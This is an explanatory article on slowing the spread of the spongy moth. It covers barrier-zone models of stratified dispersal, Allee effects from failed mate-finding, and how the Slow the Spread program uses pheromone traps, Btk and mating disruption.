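A manager should first find out whether the outlying colonies grow without new arrivals. If they don't, the manager should target the main infestation, because cleared colonies will keep coming back as long as moths arrive from it, and untreated colonies will dwindle once those arrivals stop.

If colonies do grow by themselves, removing them first is the better default. The most common reason to do otherwise is the difficulty of searching for them. A manager needs to know what share of colonies a crew can find in a year, whether the missed ones will reproduce before the next visit, and whether the agency can afford to repeat the search every year. If it can't, cutting seed output in the main infestation will probably slow the invader more than occasional searches for colonies.

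The main infestation is also the better target if crews can clear it quickly and cheaply and isolated survivors reproduce poorly. To judge this, managers need to estimate seed output at low density and the cost of treating a hectare in each place. If the invader's current damage outweighs the harm expected from its later spread, some money should go to the main infestation even though this does little to slow the front.

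Managers can measure some of this before they choose a strategy. *Satellite patches, patch expansion, and doubling time as decision metrics* (2019), a field study of buffelgrass along an Arizona road, recommends checking whether an invader is advancing through scattered colonies or as a continuous front, and how fast its patches expand. Seed output and detectability take longer to establish, and budgets are hard to predict. A manager who must start without those numbers should remove the colonies first, because in the cordgrass models, starting with the meadows was the worse mistake if the program then lost its funding.

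## How removing colonies slows a moving front

In 1998 Sharov and Liebhold published a model of a front that advances because colonies keep merging with it. They wanted to predict how much a *barrier zone* would slow the front. A barrier zone is a band at the front, moving along with it, in which crews find and remove colonies. The Forest Service was then testing this strategy in northeastern North Carolina, Michigan's Upper Peninsula, and the mountains of Virginia and West Virginia.

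### The equation for the front's speed

The model uses two functions. The first, *b*(*x*), is the number of new colonies that start each year in a square kilometre *x* km ahead of the front. It falls as *x* rises, because long jumps are rarer than short ones. The second, *n*(*a*), is the number of moths in a colony *a* years after it started.

Take a wood that the front reaches today, and suppose that the front has been advancing at a steady *v* km a year. Five years ago it was 5*v* km away, so new colonies were starting in the wood at the rate *b*(5*v*), and each of them now holds *n*(5) moths. The same reasoning works for every other age. Adding up the colonies of all ages gives the density of moths in the wood as the front arrives:

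$$K = \int_0^\infty b(va)\,n(a)\,da$$

Here *K* is the density that marks the front. If field data supply *K* and the two functions, only *v* is unknown, and only one value of *v* makes the two sides equal. A faster front would arrive before the colonies had grown enough to bring the density up to *K*, and a slower one would arrive after the density had passed *K*.

Sharov (1999), in *Stratified Dispersal*, an online explanation of the model, sets *K* at the carrying capacity, the density of moths that the forest can support. This density is hard to determine because the moth's numbers rise and crash. The speed doesn't depend on which density marks the front, provided that *b*(*x*) starts from the same line. In a steady advance, the lines on the map for 10, 30 and 100 moths per trap all move at the same speed, so entomologists can follow whichever is easiest to locate. Sharov, Liebhold and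 Roberts (1996), in *Spatial variation among counts of gypsy moths*, classified an area as infested where a trap caught more than 300 males in a year and as uninfested where it caught fewer than one. The transition zone, where outlying colonies start, grow and merge, lies between the two.

*Stratified Dispersal* gives simple forms for both functions. The founding rate falls in a straight line from *b*₀ at the front to zero at a maximum distance *x*ₘₐₓ, and each colony grows exponentially from *n*₀ moths at a rate *r*. Putting these into the equation and working out the integral gives

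$$K = \frac{b_0 n_0}{r}\cdot\frac{e^{y}-1-y}{y}, \qquad y = \frac{r\,x_{max}}{v}$$

The ratio *x*ₘₐₓ/*v* is the number of years the front takes to cross the transition zone, which is also the age of the oldest colonies it meets. The equation can't be rearranged to isolate *v*, so a computer has to find it by trial.

### A worked case

Suppose colonies can start up to 200 km ahead of the front, *r* is 1 per year (so a colony multiplies by about 2.7 every year), and *K* is set so that the untreated front moves 20 km a year. These are round numbers for illustration, not Sharov and Liebhold's estimates.

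The front then takes ten years to cross the transition zone. Only a quarter of new colonies start more than 100 km ahead of the front, but they have five to ten years to multiply before it arrives. These distant colonies supply 96 percent of the moths at the front.

Sharov and Liebhold represented the removal of colonies by cutting off *b*(*x*) beyond a chosen distance *D*. Every colony that starts farther out than *D* disappears before it can contribute, while crews leave the nearer ones alone. The integral then stops at the age *D*/*v*:

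$$K = \int_0^{D/v} b(va)\,n(a)\,da$$

Solving this for several values of *D* gives the following speeds.

| Crews remove colonies that start beyond | Share of new colonies removed | Age of the oldest remaining colonies when the front arrives (years) | Rate of spread (km per year) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 10.0 | 20.0 | 0% |
| 150 km | 6% | 8.8 | 17.1 | 15% |
| 100 km | 25% | 8.3 | 12.1 | 40% |
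| 50 km | 56% | 7.9 | 6.3 | 69% |
| 20 km | 81% | 7.8 | 2.6 | 87% |

Removing the source of 96 percent of the moths slows the front by only 40 percent because a slower front gives the remaining colonies more time to grow. At 20 km a year, colonies that start within 100 km of the front have at most five years before it arrives, and together they would reach only about one twenty-fifth of the density *K*. But they multiply by 2.7 a year, so they can make up this 25-fold shortfall in a little over three more years. The front settles at the speed that gives them this extra time, crossing the last 100 km in 8.3 years instead of five.

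In this example the front takes about eight years to cross the untreated strip, whatever the strip's width *D*, so its speed is roughly *D*/8 per year. The front stops only if *D* is zero, which means removing every colony up to the edge of the main infestation. In a separate analysis of costs and benefits, *Bioeconomics of managing the spread of exotic pest species with barrier zones*, Sharov and Liebhold (1998) concluded that stopping an invader is not the best policy unless a natural barrier helps.

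The front's speed depends far more on which colonies crews remove than on how many. Removing the most distant quarter of colonies cuts the speed to 12.1 km a year, but removing a random quarter cuts it only to 19.4. If half as many colonies started at every distance, the front would still move at 18.6 km a year, because the remaining colonies would make up the difference with less than one extra year of growth.

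Even if suppressing outbreaks in the main infestation halved the supply of colonies, the front in this model would slow by just 7 percent. Suppression would do much more if it mainly prevented the longest jumps, because halving *x*ₘₐₓ while everything else stays the same halves the front's speed. The surges in Virginia and West Virginia after distant outbreaks do not rule out this larger effect.

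### The predicted 54 percent reduction

Sharov and Liebhold calculated that removing colonies in the actual project would reduce the moth's rate of spread by 54 percent. *Stratified Dispersal* expresses the barrier zone's width as a share of the transition zone's width, and the new speed as a share of the untreated speed. An error in the maximum distance therefore changes the speed in kilometres but not the percentage reduction, as long as the barrier zone takes up the same share of the transition zone.

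Tobin (2008), in the Forest Service report *Cost Analysis and Biological Ramifications*, writes that Sharov and his coauthors used data on the moth's demography to derive an untreated speed of 17 km a year. A 54 percent reduction would lower that to about 7.8 km a year. Tobin also gives an estimate of 21.7 km a year from historical records, so the model's untreated front was about a fifth too slow.

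The model's predicted percentage reduction came closer to what happened. Sharov and Liebhold compared it with records from the mountains of Virginia and West Virginia, where the rate of spread fell by 59 percent after crews began removing colonies in 1990. The agreement is encouraging, but it rests on one before-and-after comparison in one region. The model could also have reached the right percentage through offsetting errors, by overestimating how completely crews cleared the zone and underestimating how much each colony contributed to the spread.

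Yearly measurements of the front's speed are also imprecise. In *Methods for monitoring the spread of gypsy moth*, Sharov, Liebhold and Roberts (1997) report that traps 2.5 km apart give a yearly estimate with a standard error of 13 to 21 percent of the estimate. With traps 7 km apart, the error is nearly four times as large. A difference of five percentage points between prediction and outcome is therefore weak evidence for or against the prediction.

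Sharov also describes a second model, which divides the land into a grid of cells. At each step, moths spread into neighboring cells, some make random long jumps, and the number in each cell multiplies by a fixed factor. Colonies appear, grow and merge under these rules, so the model needs no equation for the front. The barrier zone slowed the spread by a similar amount in both models, so the result probably doesn't depend on the first model leaving out local drift or replacing random jumps with an average rate. But the grid model came from the same research program, and agreement between the two models can't replace a test in another region.

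### Where the barrier zone begins and ends

The Slow the Spread program used two bands between 2000 and 2006. The Evaluation Zone, about 70 km wide, bordered the main infestation. Crews set traps there mainly to measure the front and rarely treated anything. The action area, where crews removed colonies, lay beyond it and was about 100 km wide. Tobin traces both widths to Sharov and Liebhold's research, which showed that most new colonies arise within these distances of the main infestation.

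In the worked case, the inner edge is 70 km ahead of the front and crews remove every colony that starts beyond it. This slows the front by 57 percent, to 8.7 km a year. The reduction is close to Sharov and Liebhold's 54 percent, though partly by luck, because the worked case uses round numbers. Moving the edge closer would slow the front further but would add a lot of work, because 58 percent of new colonies start in those first 70 km. Many of these colonies would also merge with the main infestation before crews could treat them.

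The choice of outer edge is less obvious, since a few colonies start beyond 170 km and the table suggests that the most distant ones matter most. But crews don't have to reach those colonies immediately, because the action area moves with the front. A colony that starts 190 km ahead of a front moving at 8.7 km a year will be inside the area in just over two years and will stay there for more than eleven. An area only 10 km wide would pass over it in about a year. If crews found half the remaining colonies in each annual search, they would miss about half of all colonies in the narrow area and almost none in the wide one.

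To slow the front substantially, crews have to remove older colonies that the zone moves onto as well as new ones that start inside it. *Stratified Dispersal* describes the barrier by setting *b*(*x*) to zero within the zone, which prevents only the new ones. This is equivalent to Sharov and Liebhold's cut-off if the zone extends to the limit of colonization, but otherwise the results can differ greatly. In the worked case, if the zone runs from 50 to 100 km ahead of the front and crews remove every colony that starts there but ignore those that started farther out, the front slows only from 20 km a year to 19.9.

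Sharov, Liebhold and Roberts (1998), in *Optimizing the use of barrier zones to slow the spread*, looked for the zone layout that would slow the front at the lowest cost. They modelled spending on traps and treatments at each distance, using parameters estimated from data collected in the central Appalachians. Costs were lowest when both trap density and the amount of treatment fell with distance. On this approach, the zone should end where trapping another kilometre would cost more than the resulting slowdown is worth.

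Despite the finding that distant colonies matter most, a program can sensibly search distant ground thinly and still give priority to any colony it finds there. Colonies are scarcer far from the front, so a trap there is less likely to find one, and crews will have several more chances before the front arrives. Slow the Spread does something like this. Tobin reports that managers give higher priority to dense colonies far from the main infestation, while most of the work takes place closer in. Half of the area that crews treated with a low dose of synthetic female scent lay within about 33 km of the action area's inner edge. Trapping at the outer edge cost just over a third as much per kilometre of width as at the inner edge.

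The result of the cost model changed most when Sharov, Liebhold and Roberts varied the maximum distance at which colonies can start, probably because the front's speed in the equation is directly proportional to that distance but barely depends on the number of colonies. The maximum distance is also one of the hardest quantities to measure, because it depends on the rarest events. An egg mass on a car bound for Oregon would increase it to thousands of kilometres, though such a colony contributes nothing to the general advance for centuries. The useful figure is the distance within which nearly all the colonies that contribute to the advance start, and choosing it takes some judgment.

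Tobin also considered what the program should do with less money. He advised against spacing the traps more widely, because earlier work had optimized the grids. He proposed keeping the full 170 km width but narrowing the action area and widening the Evaluation Zone, which saves on traps and treatments. In the worked example, halving the action area to 50 km moves its inner edge from 70 to 120 km ahead of the front and raises the front's speed from 8.7 to 14.2 km a year.

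### Missed colonies, uneven habitat and chance

So far we have assumed that crews remove every colony that starts beyond *D*. Real crews miss some, and a missed colony keeps growing. Suppose that in the worked case the barrier zone covers everything more than 100 km ahead of the front. Each year, crews destroy a random share of the colonies in the zone, working steadily through the year.

| Share of colonies in the zone destroyed each year | Rate of spread (km per year) |
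|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0 |
| 30% | 17.7 |
| 50% | 15.8 |
| 80% | 13.3 |
| 90% | 12.8 |
| 100% | 12.1 |

Removing 30 percent of colonies a year was enough in the earlier example of separate circles, whose relative growth slowed as they expanded. It achieves little here because each colony multiplies by 2.7 every year for as long as it lasts. Crews have to destroy about 63 percent of colonies a year to keep the combined population of those founded in the same year from growing. Very few colonies survive many rounds of searching, but those few are by far the largest.

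The table is probably too pessimistic for the moth. As a colony grows, its moths turn up in more traps, so crews are least likely to miss the colonies that would do the most harm. Growth also eventually slows as a colony runs out of leaves. Still, the comparison means the 30 percent figure from the weed models shouldn't be applied to a fast-breeding insect.

Traps also produce false alarms. Sharov, Liebhold and Roberts concluded in their work on monitoring that catches of fewer than three males probably come from moths carried in on the wind, while larger catches probably come from a colony breeding nearby. They recommended a threshold of ten males per trap when deciding on control. A higher threshold means fewer wasted treatments but gives small colonies longer to grow. In the worked case, a colony left untreated for another year has 2.7 times as many moths. Bogich, Liebhold and Shea (2008)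 later calculated the best trap density from the costs of both detection and eradication, whereas most earlier models counted only one.

**Uneven habitat.** Sharov and Liebhold's equation uses the same *b*(*x*) and *n*(*a*) everywhere along the front, but forests differ in how well they feed the moth, and roads and campgrounds determine where egg masses arrive. In the worked case, lowering the growth rate *r* from 1 to 0.5 slows the untreated front from 20 to 10.8 km a year. According to the monitoring study, the Appalachians are unusual and its findings might not apply elsewhere. The prediction of 54 percent for those mountains is therefore weak evidence about Wisconsin, where the moth has spread consistently faster.

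The equation also gives only an average speed, not how much a single year or invasion might differ from it. In *The role of barrier zones in controlling invasive species*, White and Hastings tested barrier zones using flour beetles in 96 rows of six connected boxes. They started each population in the first box, let the adults disperse once per generation for four generations, and removed a set fraction of beetles from chosen boxes, which formed the barrier. Widening the barrier was generally more effective than removing a larger fraction of the beetles, but three boxes were not much better than two.

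Rows given the same treatment still turned out differently. Under every treatment, including the most intensive, beetles reached the last box in at least one row and failed to reach it in at least one other. The total number of beetles varied most where White and Hastings had done least to control them. A weak program could therefore look successful by chance, or a fairly good one look useless, and managers of a real invasion see only one run. The experiment didn't test the mechanism in Sharov and Liebhold's model, though, because the beetles moved from box to box and made no rare long jumps that could found colonies far ahead.

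The steady speed is a simplification. *Edge density key to controlling gypsy moth spread*, an Innovations Report news account of research by Bjornstad, Johnson, Liebhold and Tobin, describes regular pulses in the moth's American invasion, with rapid spread alternating with little movement. The researchers traced the pulses to outlying colonies that shrink when their density is too low. Sharov and Liebhold's equation instead assumes that every colony grows by the same proportion each year from the day it starts, however few moths it contains.

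## Why a small colony can die out without being wiped out

A spongy moth colony can disappear even if nobody treats it and its trees have plenty of leaves. When adults are scarce, many females die before a male finds them. The next generation is then smaller, its females are even harder to find, and the colony shrinks faster. Ecologists call the density below which a population shrinks on its own the *Allee threshold*, after W. C. Allee, who wrote about animal aggregations in 1931. The moth has a threshold because its Allee effect, the drop in growth rate at low density, is strong. Where the effect is weak, as it probably is in cordgrass, a sparse population still grows, but slowly.

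### How females go unmated

Tobin, Robinet and colleagues consider failure to find mates the main cause of the moth's Allee effect. A male has to reach a flightless female during the few days when both are alive. In a new colony, the moths are spread out and mature on different days, and both keep the sexes apart, according to *Dispersion in time and space affect mating success and Allee effects* (Robinet, Lance and colleagues, 2008).

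The moths in a colony begin to scatter as caterpillars. Suppose a mass of 300 eggs hatches in a wood and 2 percent of the caterpillars reach adulthood. That leaves six moths, perhaps three of each sex. If the caterpillars drifted up to 200 metres, those six moths are spread over about 13 hectares.

Males usually emerge a few days before females, and each sex emerges over days to weeks, so an early male may be dead before the last female emerges. Walter and Liebhold, in their chapter of Coleman and Liebhold's report, explain that cold weather widens the gap between the sexes and spreads out emergence within each sex. In a cold place, fewer of a colony's adults are therefore available to mate on any one day. The same may be true on hilly ground, where moths at different elevations mature at different times.

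Small colonies also do worse in fragmented forest. In release experiments, males flew about as far in open fields as in woods, but they rarely crossed from woods into a field. In a simulation of the moth's spread, Allee effects were stronger and the advance was slower where the forest was fragmented, though mainly because caterpillars that drifted onto open ground died.

### From unmated females to a shrinking colony

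The usual formula for a female's chance of mating is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda m}$$

where *m* is the density of males and *λ* measures how easily they find her. If each of many males has a small, independent chance of reaching her, *λm* is the average number that do, and *e*^(−*λm*) is the chance that none does. Panetta and Cacho's formula for crews looking for weeds has the same form, with people as the searchers instead of moths.

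Entomologists use trap catches as a proxy for *m*. Sharov, in *Gypsy Moth Mating Success*, an online account of a field study, gives *λ* as 0.15 when *m* is the number of males a trap catches in a day. On average, a trap catches about seven males for every one that reaches a female. He multiplies the daily catch by 15 to get the season's catch, so if a trap catches *A* males in a season, a female's chance of mating in one day is 1 − *e*^(−0.01*A*).

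A colony's growth also depends on how many offspring survive. In *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth, Lymantria dispar*, Vercken, Kramer and colleagues (2011) use 150 female eggs per mated female and 2 percent survival, which gives three adult daughters. Predators can kill about half the females in a day. If we therefore assume that each female has one day to attract a mate, at least a third must mate that day for the colony to replace itself.

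| Males per trap this season | Females that mate | Daughters per female | Males per trap next season |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.29 | 3 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.54 | 11 |
| 40 | 33% | 0.99 | 40 |
| 80 | 55% | 1.65 | 132 |
| 160 | 80% | 2.39 | 383 |

The threshold here is about 40 males per trap. A colony that starts at 80 reaches 132, then 291, then 825. One that starts at 20 falls to 11, then 3, then less than one.

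Far below the threshold, halving a colony's density halves the number of females and roughly halves each female's chance of mating. The next generation is therefore about a quarter of the size it would have been.

The figure of 40 is probably too high, because Vercken and colleagues chose a cautious survival rate. If six daughters survive instead of three, the threshold falls to 18. If three survive but females have three days to attract a mate, it falls to 14. *Mazes to Study the Effects of Spatial Complexity, Predation and Population Density on Mate Finding* describes the threshold as a matter of probability, with populations above it likely to grow and those below it likely to disappear.

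### Females set out in the woods

The value of 0.15 comes from an experiment by Sharov, Liebhold and Ravlin (1995), in *Prediction of gypsy moth (Lepidoptera: Lymantriidae) mating success from pheromone trap counts*. In 1993 and 1994 they set out four scent traps and 18 to 30 tethered females in each of nine sparse, newly founded populations in Virginia and West Virginia, then dissected females to check for sperm. More females had mated where the traps caught more males. Predators, probably mainly ants, killed an average of 52 percent of the females a day.

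Contarini and colleagues repeated the test in northern Wisconsin in 2003 and 2008, and mating again rose with density. But where traps caught fewer than five males, more females mated than in Virginia and West Virginia, and some mated even where traps caught none. Onufrieva, in another chapter of Coleman and Liebhold's report, suggests that the traps may partly explain this. Lures release scent at different rates in Minnesota and North Carolina, so the same catch can represent different numbers of moths. Traps also miss most males. In one experiment, a male right beside the trap had an estimated 37 percent chance of being caught, and a male 26 metres away had half that chance.

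Onufrieva's chapter also describes a pooled analysis of studies published between 1974 and 2010. In its middle estimate, half of females mate when the season's catch is 207 males per trap, compared with 69 in Sharov's formula. The figure was about 7 under the conditions most favorable to mating and more than 700 under unfavorable ones, so a threshold from one place is a poor guide to the threshold in another.

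*Invasion speed is affected by geographical variation in the strength of Allee effects* (Tobin, Whitmire and colleagues, 2007) estimated the threshold in each region from the program's trap records. The threshold varied from place to place and over time, and the front advanced more slowly in regions where the threshold was high. We would expect this if failed colonies hold the front back. But immigration could produce some of the same pattern, because males that blow into a region help sparse colonies grow and so make the region's threshold look lower.

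### The minimum area

Even a dense colony can fail if it covers too little ground. Small colonies have a lot of edge for their area, which helps them expand quickly but becomes a weakness below a certain size, because moths that drift out across the edge end up where mates are too scarce. A colony can grow only if its middle produces more moths than are lost across its edge. The area at which production and losses balance is the *critical area*, which Lewis and Kareiva predicted mathematically in 1993.

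Vercken and colleagues looked for it in 12 pairs of consecutive years between 1996 and 2008, using records from more than 100,000 traps a year between Wisconsin and North Carolina. They assigned each trap the area closer to it than to any other trap, and joined neighboring areas if both traps had caught a male. Each joined patch counted as one colony. They excluded traps within 1.5 km of treated ground and analyzed between 572 and 1,885 patches for each pair of years. They counted a patch as persisting if any trap in it caught at least one male the following year.

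Larger patches persisted more often in all 12 comparisons, and denser patches did so in ten, after an adjustment for area. Vercken and colleagues defined the critical area as the size at which half of patches persist. At most places where traps caught moths, it was between 1 and 100 km², equivalent to a circle with a radius of 0.6 to 5.6 km. Patches farther from the main infestation had to be larger to have the same chance of persisting.

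Vercken and colleagues' definition of persistence may exaggerate the effect of area, because a patch with 20 traps has 20 chances to catch a stray male the next year, while a patch with one trap has only one. But two other findings support a real effect. Year-to-year changes in the patches' areas were consistent with it, and a model of the moth's breeding and dispersal produced a critical area for every set of values they tried. The model is much less useful for predicting the size of that area, because the critical radius varied up to a hundredfold over the plausible range of values.

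Small colonies might also die out by chance. Vercken and colleagues calculated that if every female mates and leaves three surviving daughters on average, a colony of three females has about one chance in 5,000 of dying out. For a single mated female, the same calculation gives about 6 percent, which is still low given that most new colonies fail. But the calculation assumes that each egg's survival is independent, whereas scraping an egg mass off a trailer kills the whole family at once.

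### How treatment uses the threshold

Crews may not have to remove every individual from a population with a strong Allee effect. *Can a Mate‐Finding Allee Effect Be Elicited to Help Eradicate Invasive Mammals?* explains that such a population could go extinct without further intervention once its density falls below a threshold.

If crews spray the colony with 80 males per trap in spring and kill three-quarters of the caterpillars, it will have 20 males per trap that summer. That is below the threshold of 40, so the colony will die out over the next few years. If it instead tripled every year regardless of density, it would have 60 males per trap a year later and 180 the year after that.

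In mating disruption, crews spread synthetic female scent through the wood. The scent doesn't kill moths, but it keeps males from finding females, largely because they follow false trails. In the formula, this lowers *λ*, so it takes more males to find the same share of the females, and the threshold rises. If the scent cuts *λ* by 90 percent, the threshold in the example goes from about 40 males per trap to about 400.

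The threshold doesn't have to stay that high for long. With the added scent, the colony of 80 males per trap falls to 18 the next year (counting what traps would catch without the scent). That is below the ordinary threshold, so the colony keeps shrinking after the scent has gone. A colony of 300 falls only to 233, which is still above the ordinary threshold, so it recovers. In this example, one season of scent is enough to make colonies of up to about 120 males per trap die out, although the raised threshold is more than three times as high.

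Between 2013 and 2015, Onufrieva and colleagues created artificial populations of different densities to find the real limit. They concluded that a low dose of scent fails when traps catch more than 20 males a day, which corresponds to a catch of between 115 and 344 males over a season. This result roughly agrees with the example but does not test it, because they measured how many females mated, not whether colonies later died out.

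Disruption may also help when it only delays mating. In laboratory tests, fewer females were fertilized when either partner was older or when the male had mated several times.

### Immigrants and pulses

Both treatments rely on few moths arriving from elsewhere. Males that blow in bring no females, but they can rescue a sparse colony by mating with females that would otherwise go unmated. In the untreated example, for each male per trap that blows in every summer, the colony needs one fewer local male per trap to avoid shrinking. If 30 males per trap blow in, a colony with 20 per trap of its own grows by 18 percent that year instead of shrinking by almost half. Egg masses that people carry in add females as well as males.

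There are signs that males do arrive this way. Between 2006 and 2007, small catches appeared fairly evenly across a large area of the North Carolina piedmont, which suggests wind more than the growth of any one colony. Traps with electronic counters recorded male flight seasons that averaged 24 days, but the longest lasted 93, presumably because some of the males had developed in a different climate.

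Sharov, Leonard and colleagues (2002), in *Evaluation of Preventive Treatments in Low-Density Gypsy Moth Populations Using Pheromone Traps*, found that treatments were more successful where moth counts outside the treated block had been low compared with those inside. Immigration would explain this, but high counts outside might also mean that the colony extended past the block and crews had treated only part of it.

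Haubrock and colleagues use the term *sink* for a population that can't sustain itself without immigration. A moth colony is a sink if its density is below the threshold. It matters to the advance only if enough immigrants arrive to raise its density above the threshold, where it can grow by itself.

Outbreaks in the main infestation can supply those immigrants, which is why the front advances in pulses. In quiet years few moths arrive ahead of the front, most colonies there stay below the threshold, and the front stalls or retreats. After an outbreak, many colonies receive immigrants at about the same time and cross the threshold together. Johnson and colleagues linked the pulses to outbreaks in 2006, and the surges in Virginia and West Virginia that Walter and colleagues described in 2015 fit this account. Sparse populations also surged forward in Indiana and Ohio between 2019 and 2020,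 and most of them persisted in 2021 and had expanded somewhat.

In Sharov and Liebhold's equation, halving the supply of new colonies slowed the front by only 7 percent, because each colony grew at the same rate however few moths it started with. If a colony can grow only when several arrivals land near one another, halving the supply could prevent many colonies from taking hold. Suppressing outbreaks behind the front may therefore slow the moth more than the equation predicts. Walter and Liebhold have called for a realistic model of the moth's spread that includes chance and the effects of treatment, which could help estimate how much more.

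## How the Slow the Spread program finds and treats colonies

Federal and state crews twice tried to hold a line against the spongy moth before they had a good way to find its small colonies. The first line, the Barrier Zone of 1923, ran from Canada to Long Island along the Champlain and Hudson valleys. States treated outbreaks east of it, and state and federal crews attacked moths they found inside it. Their methods included soaking egg masses in creosote, wrapping trunks in burlap to trap caterpillars, and spraying lead arsenate. In the 1930s the Civilian Conservation Corps, a federal jobs program, supplied much of the labor.

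Coleman and Liebhold judge that this barrier slowed the moth's spread. But by 1939 moths had spread throughout the zone, and funding ended in 1941, when the United States entered the Second World War. The moth continued to spread slowly until about 1965, so the barrier can explain only part of the slow period.

The second barrier, the Gypsy Moth Appraisal Program of 1953 to 1958, ran from the Adirondacks to the Allegheny Plateau and depended on aerial spraying of DDT. Moths overran this one too, and the program ended. Coleman and Liebhold also mention the criticism of DDT in Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which came out in 1962, after the program had ended, and helped rule out another barrier like it.

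### What pheromone traps made possible

The early crews found colonies mostly by sight. They counted egg masses, looked under burlap bands, and hung traps baited with live caged females. Counting egg masses works poorly where moths are sparse. A 1980s pest-management project in Maryland classed a wood as low-density if it had fewer than about 150 egg masses per hectare, but a new colony might have three in the whole wood.

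Chemists identified the female's scent in 1970, and by 1977 researchers had shown that males respond to one of its two mirror-image forms. A cheap trap with a synthetic lure could then hang in the woods all summer and attract males from a colony nobody could see. According to Sharov and colleagues, traps replaced egg mass surveys, which would have cost too much over a large area. Some states still use both. Wisconsin DATCP's *Slow the Spread Program*, a leaflet from the state's agriculture department, lists trapping and egg mass surveys as the basis for choosing where to spray. It adds that the traps aren't a means of control, although the program caught more than 9.7 million males between 2001 and 2020.

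Three projects turned the traps into a system. In the Maryland project (1983–1987), crews hung traps 1 km apart across 20,000 hectares and tested various treatments. The project had three entomologists, 15 to 25 seasonal workers and about $441,000 a year. Moths were so scarce in both the project and comparison areas that nobody could tell whether the treatments had worked. The project did show that crews could run such a system across farms, suburbs and forest.

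The Appalachian project (1988–1992) covered 38 counties in Virginia and West Virginia, about 5.2 million hectares. Its crews divided the land into zones by trap catch and handled each zone differently. They still relied on insecticide and used mating disruption on only 3 percent of the area they treated. The Slow the Spread pilot then took over the project's aim of slowing the moth and tested the strategy in 24 counties, at about $2.7 million a year in the mid-1990s. The use of mating disruption rose to 32 percent of the treated area. The Forest Service extended the strategy along the whole front around the turn of the century and formally adopted the national program in August 2000.

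### From a first catch to a map

The wood where the camper van left an egg mass, 30 km beyond the main infestation, is in the inner half of the action area. Traps there hang 2 km apart, or one for every 4 km². In the outer half they hang 3 km apart, or one for every 9 km². The wood is at most 1.4 km from a trap, but even a male 26 metres from a trap has less than a one in five chance of being caught in it. The few moths that emerge in the first summer will therefore probably go unnoticed.

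Each year the program employs about 175 seasonal trappers, many of them teachers, students and retirees. Each trapper uses a phone or tablet to find a small circle around a point on the grid. Trapping starts in late March in the south, while some traps near Lake Superior don't go up until July. Trappers take all the traps down between August and October. Most traps are small delta traps, which work less well once they hold about a dozen male moths. Where crews expect more, they use milk carton traps, which hold hundreds.

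Trappers skip about 3 percent of the planned sites, usually because the ground is too wet or steep or a landowner refuses. Supervisors recheck about 13 percent of the traps, and nearly 99 percent of those pass. Missed colonies are therefore more likely to result from the distance between traps than from careless work.

Suppose that after a few years one trap near the wood catches 25 males while its neighbors catch none. In the autumn, a computer program called the decision algorithm compares the catches in each place with those around it. It flags the wood as a "potential problem area", meaning a likely new colony, and recommends what to do about it. Coleman and Liebhold report an average of 730 flagged areas a year from 2000 to 2020. The main recommendations differed as follows:

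| Recommendation | Areas per year | Average distance from the infested area (km) | Average highest catch in one trap that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 362 | 18 | 28 |
| Map with a finer grid | 147 | 43 | 42 |
| Treat | 66 | 45 | 92 |

Most of the other flagged areas were places that crews had just treated or that managers had entered themselves.

The distances fit Sharov and Liebhold's model, in which the colonies farthest from the front speed it up the most. The algorithm mostly leaves alone colonies that the main infestation will soon absorb. Whether more distant colonies are mapped or treated immediately seems to depend on the size of the catch, since the two groups lie about equally far out.

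Coleman and Liebhold say that the algorithm recommended treating 13 percent of flagged areas, but 66 recommended treatments a year is only 9 percent of 730 flagged areas. The higher figure may be an average of yearly or regional percentages. Either way, managers treated more colonies than the algorithm recommended, about 151 a year. They followed its advice on treatment about 86 percent of the time, which is possible if they carried out most of the recommended treatments and then added their own. In Wisconsin, for example, managers often treat colonies with catches of around five males per trap. The algorithm usually wouldn't recommend treating these, but sparse colonies survive unusually well there. As of the 2023 report, the program had discussed changing the algorithm to reflect this but had not done so.

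For the wood with 25 males, the likely recommendation is a finer grid of traps the next summer. Sharov and colleagues describe traps 0.5 km apart, 16 times as dense as the 2 km grid. In practice, nearly two-thirds of these mapping traps have been 1 km apart, and a few only 250 metres apart.

Mapping a colony costs little compared with spraying ground that doesn't need it. From 2000 to 2020, a trap cost an average of $67, including the trapper's visits and the database. Treatment cost about $32 a hectare. (The 2023 report gives $12.96 per 0.04 hectares, but the program's total spending only fits that price if the area is 0.4 hectares, about an acre.) Trapping a 4 km by 4 km square on a 0.5 km grid takes 64 traps and costs about $4,300, while treating the whole square costs about $51,000. Mapping therefore saves money if it lets planners leave a tenth of the square untreated.

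It also takes a year. If the colony multiplies by 2.7 annually, as in the earlier example, the trap that caught 25 males will catch about 68 the next summer, which is enough for managers to switch to a more expensive treatment.

### Btk or mating disruption

Managers generally use mating disruption where traps catch fewer than 60 males each, and insecticide where they catch more or where crews find egg masses or pupae. In Onufrieva and colleagues' experiments, mating disruption with a low dose of scent failed at 115 to 344 males per trap. The cutoff is well below that range, which leaves a margin for colonies that are denser than the trap catches indicate.

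The usual insecticide is *Bacillus thuringiensis* var. *kurstaki*, or Btk, a soil bacterium that kills caterpillars when they eat it. It lasts less than a week on leaves, so aircraft usually spray each block twice, seven to ten days apart. Spraying works best when about half the caterpillars have molted for the first time. Crews need cool, humid air and winds below about 10 km an hour. Btk can also kill caterpillars of other species, so where rare butterflies or moths live, the program can use Gypchek, a virus that infects only the spongy moth. The Forest Service can't buy Gypchek commercially, and making it requires rearing and infecting large numbers of caterpillars.

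Mating disruption comes later in the year. Planes spread the synthetic scent once, seven to ten days before the males start to fly, and can work in winds of up to about 32 km an hour. The scent affects only the spongy moth. Until 2016 the program mostly used plastic flakes that released the scent slowly, and since 2017 it has used a biodegradable product called SPLAT. According to Sharov and colleagues, the traditional dose was 30 grams an acre, and by 2002 the program recommended 15. It now uses either 15 or 6 grams an acre.

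Mating disruption became the standard treatment partly because of its price, and it accounted for 88 percent of the area treated from 2000 to 2020. In 2002 it cost about $17 an acre at the 15-gram dose, compared with $26 to $28 for two rounds of Btk. Diflubenzuron, an insecticide that stops caterpillars from forming a new skin, cost even less, at $12 to $15, but it can also harm aquatic invertebrates. The Appalachian project had used it on almost half of its treated area, while the national program has used it on only about 0.2 percent, so cost clearly wasn't the only consideration.

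The average mating disruption block covered about 2,000 hectares, more than eight times the area of the average Btk block. Dense colonies are probably more compact. Crews can combine the methods by spraying insecticide on a crowded core and spreading scent across the sparser population around it. A February 2026 announcement from the N.C. Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services, *NCDA&CS expects to treat spongy (gypsy) moth infestations in seven N.C. counties*, describes plans to use both methods in Haywood and Stokes counties.

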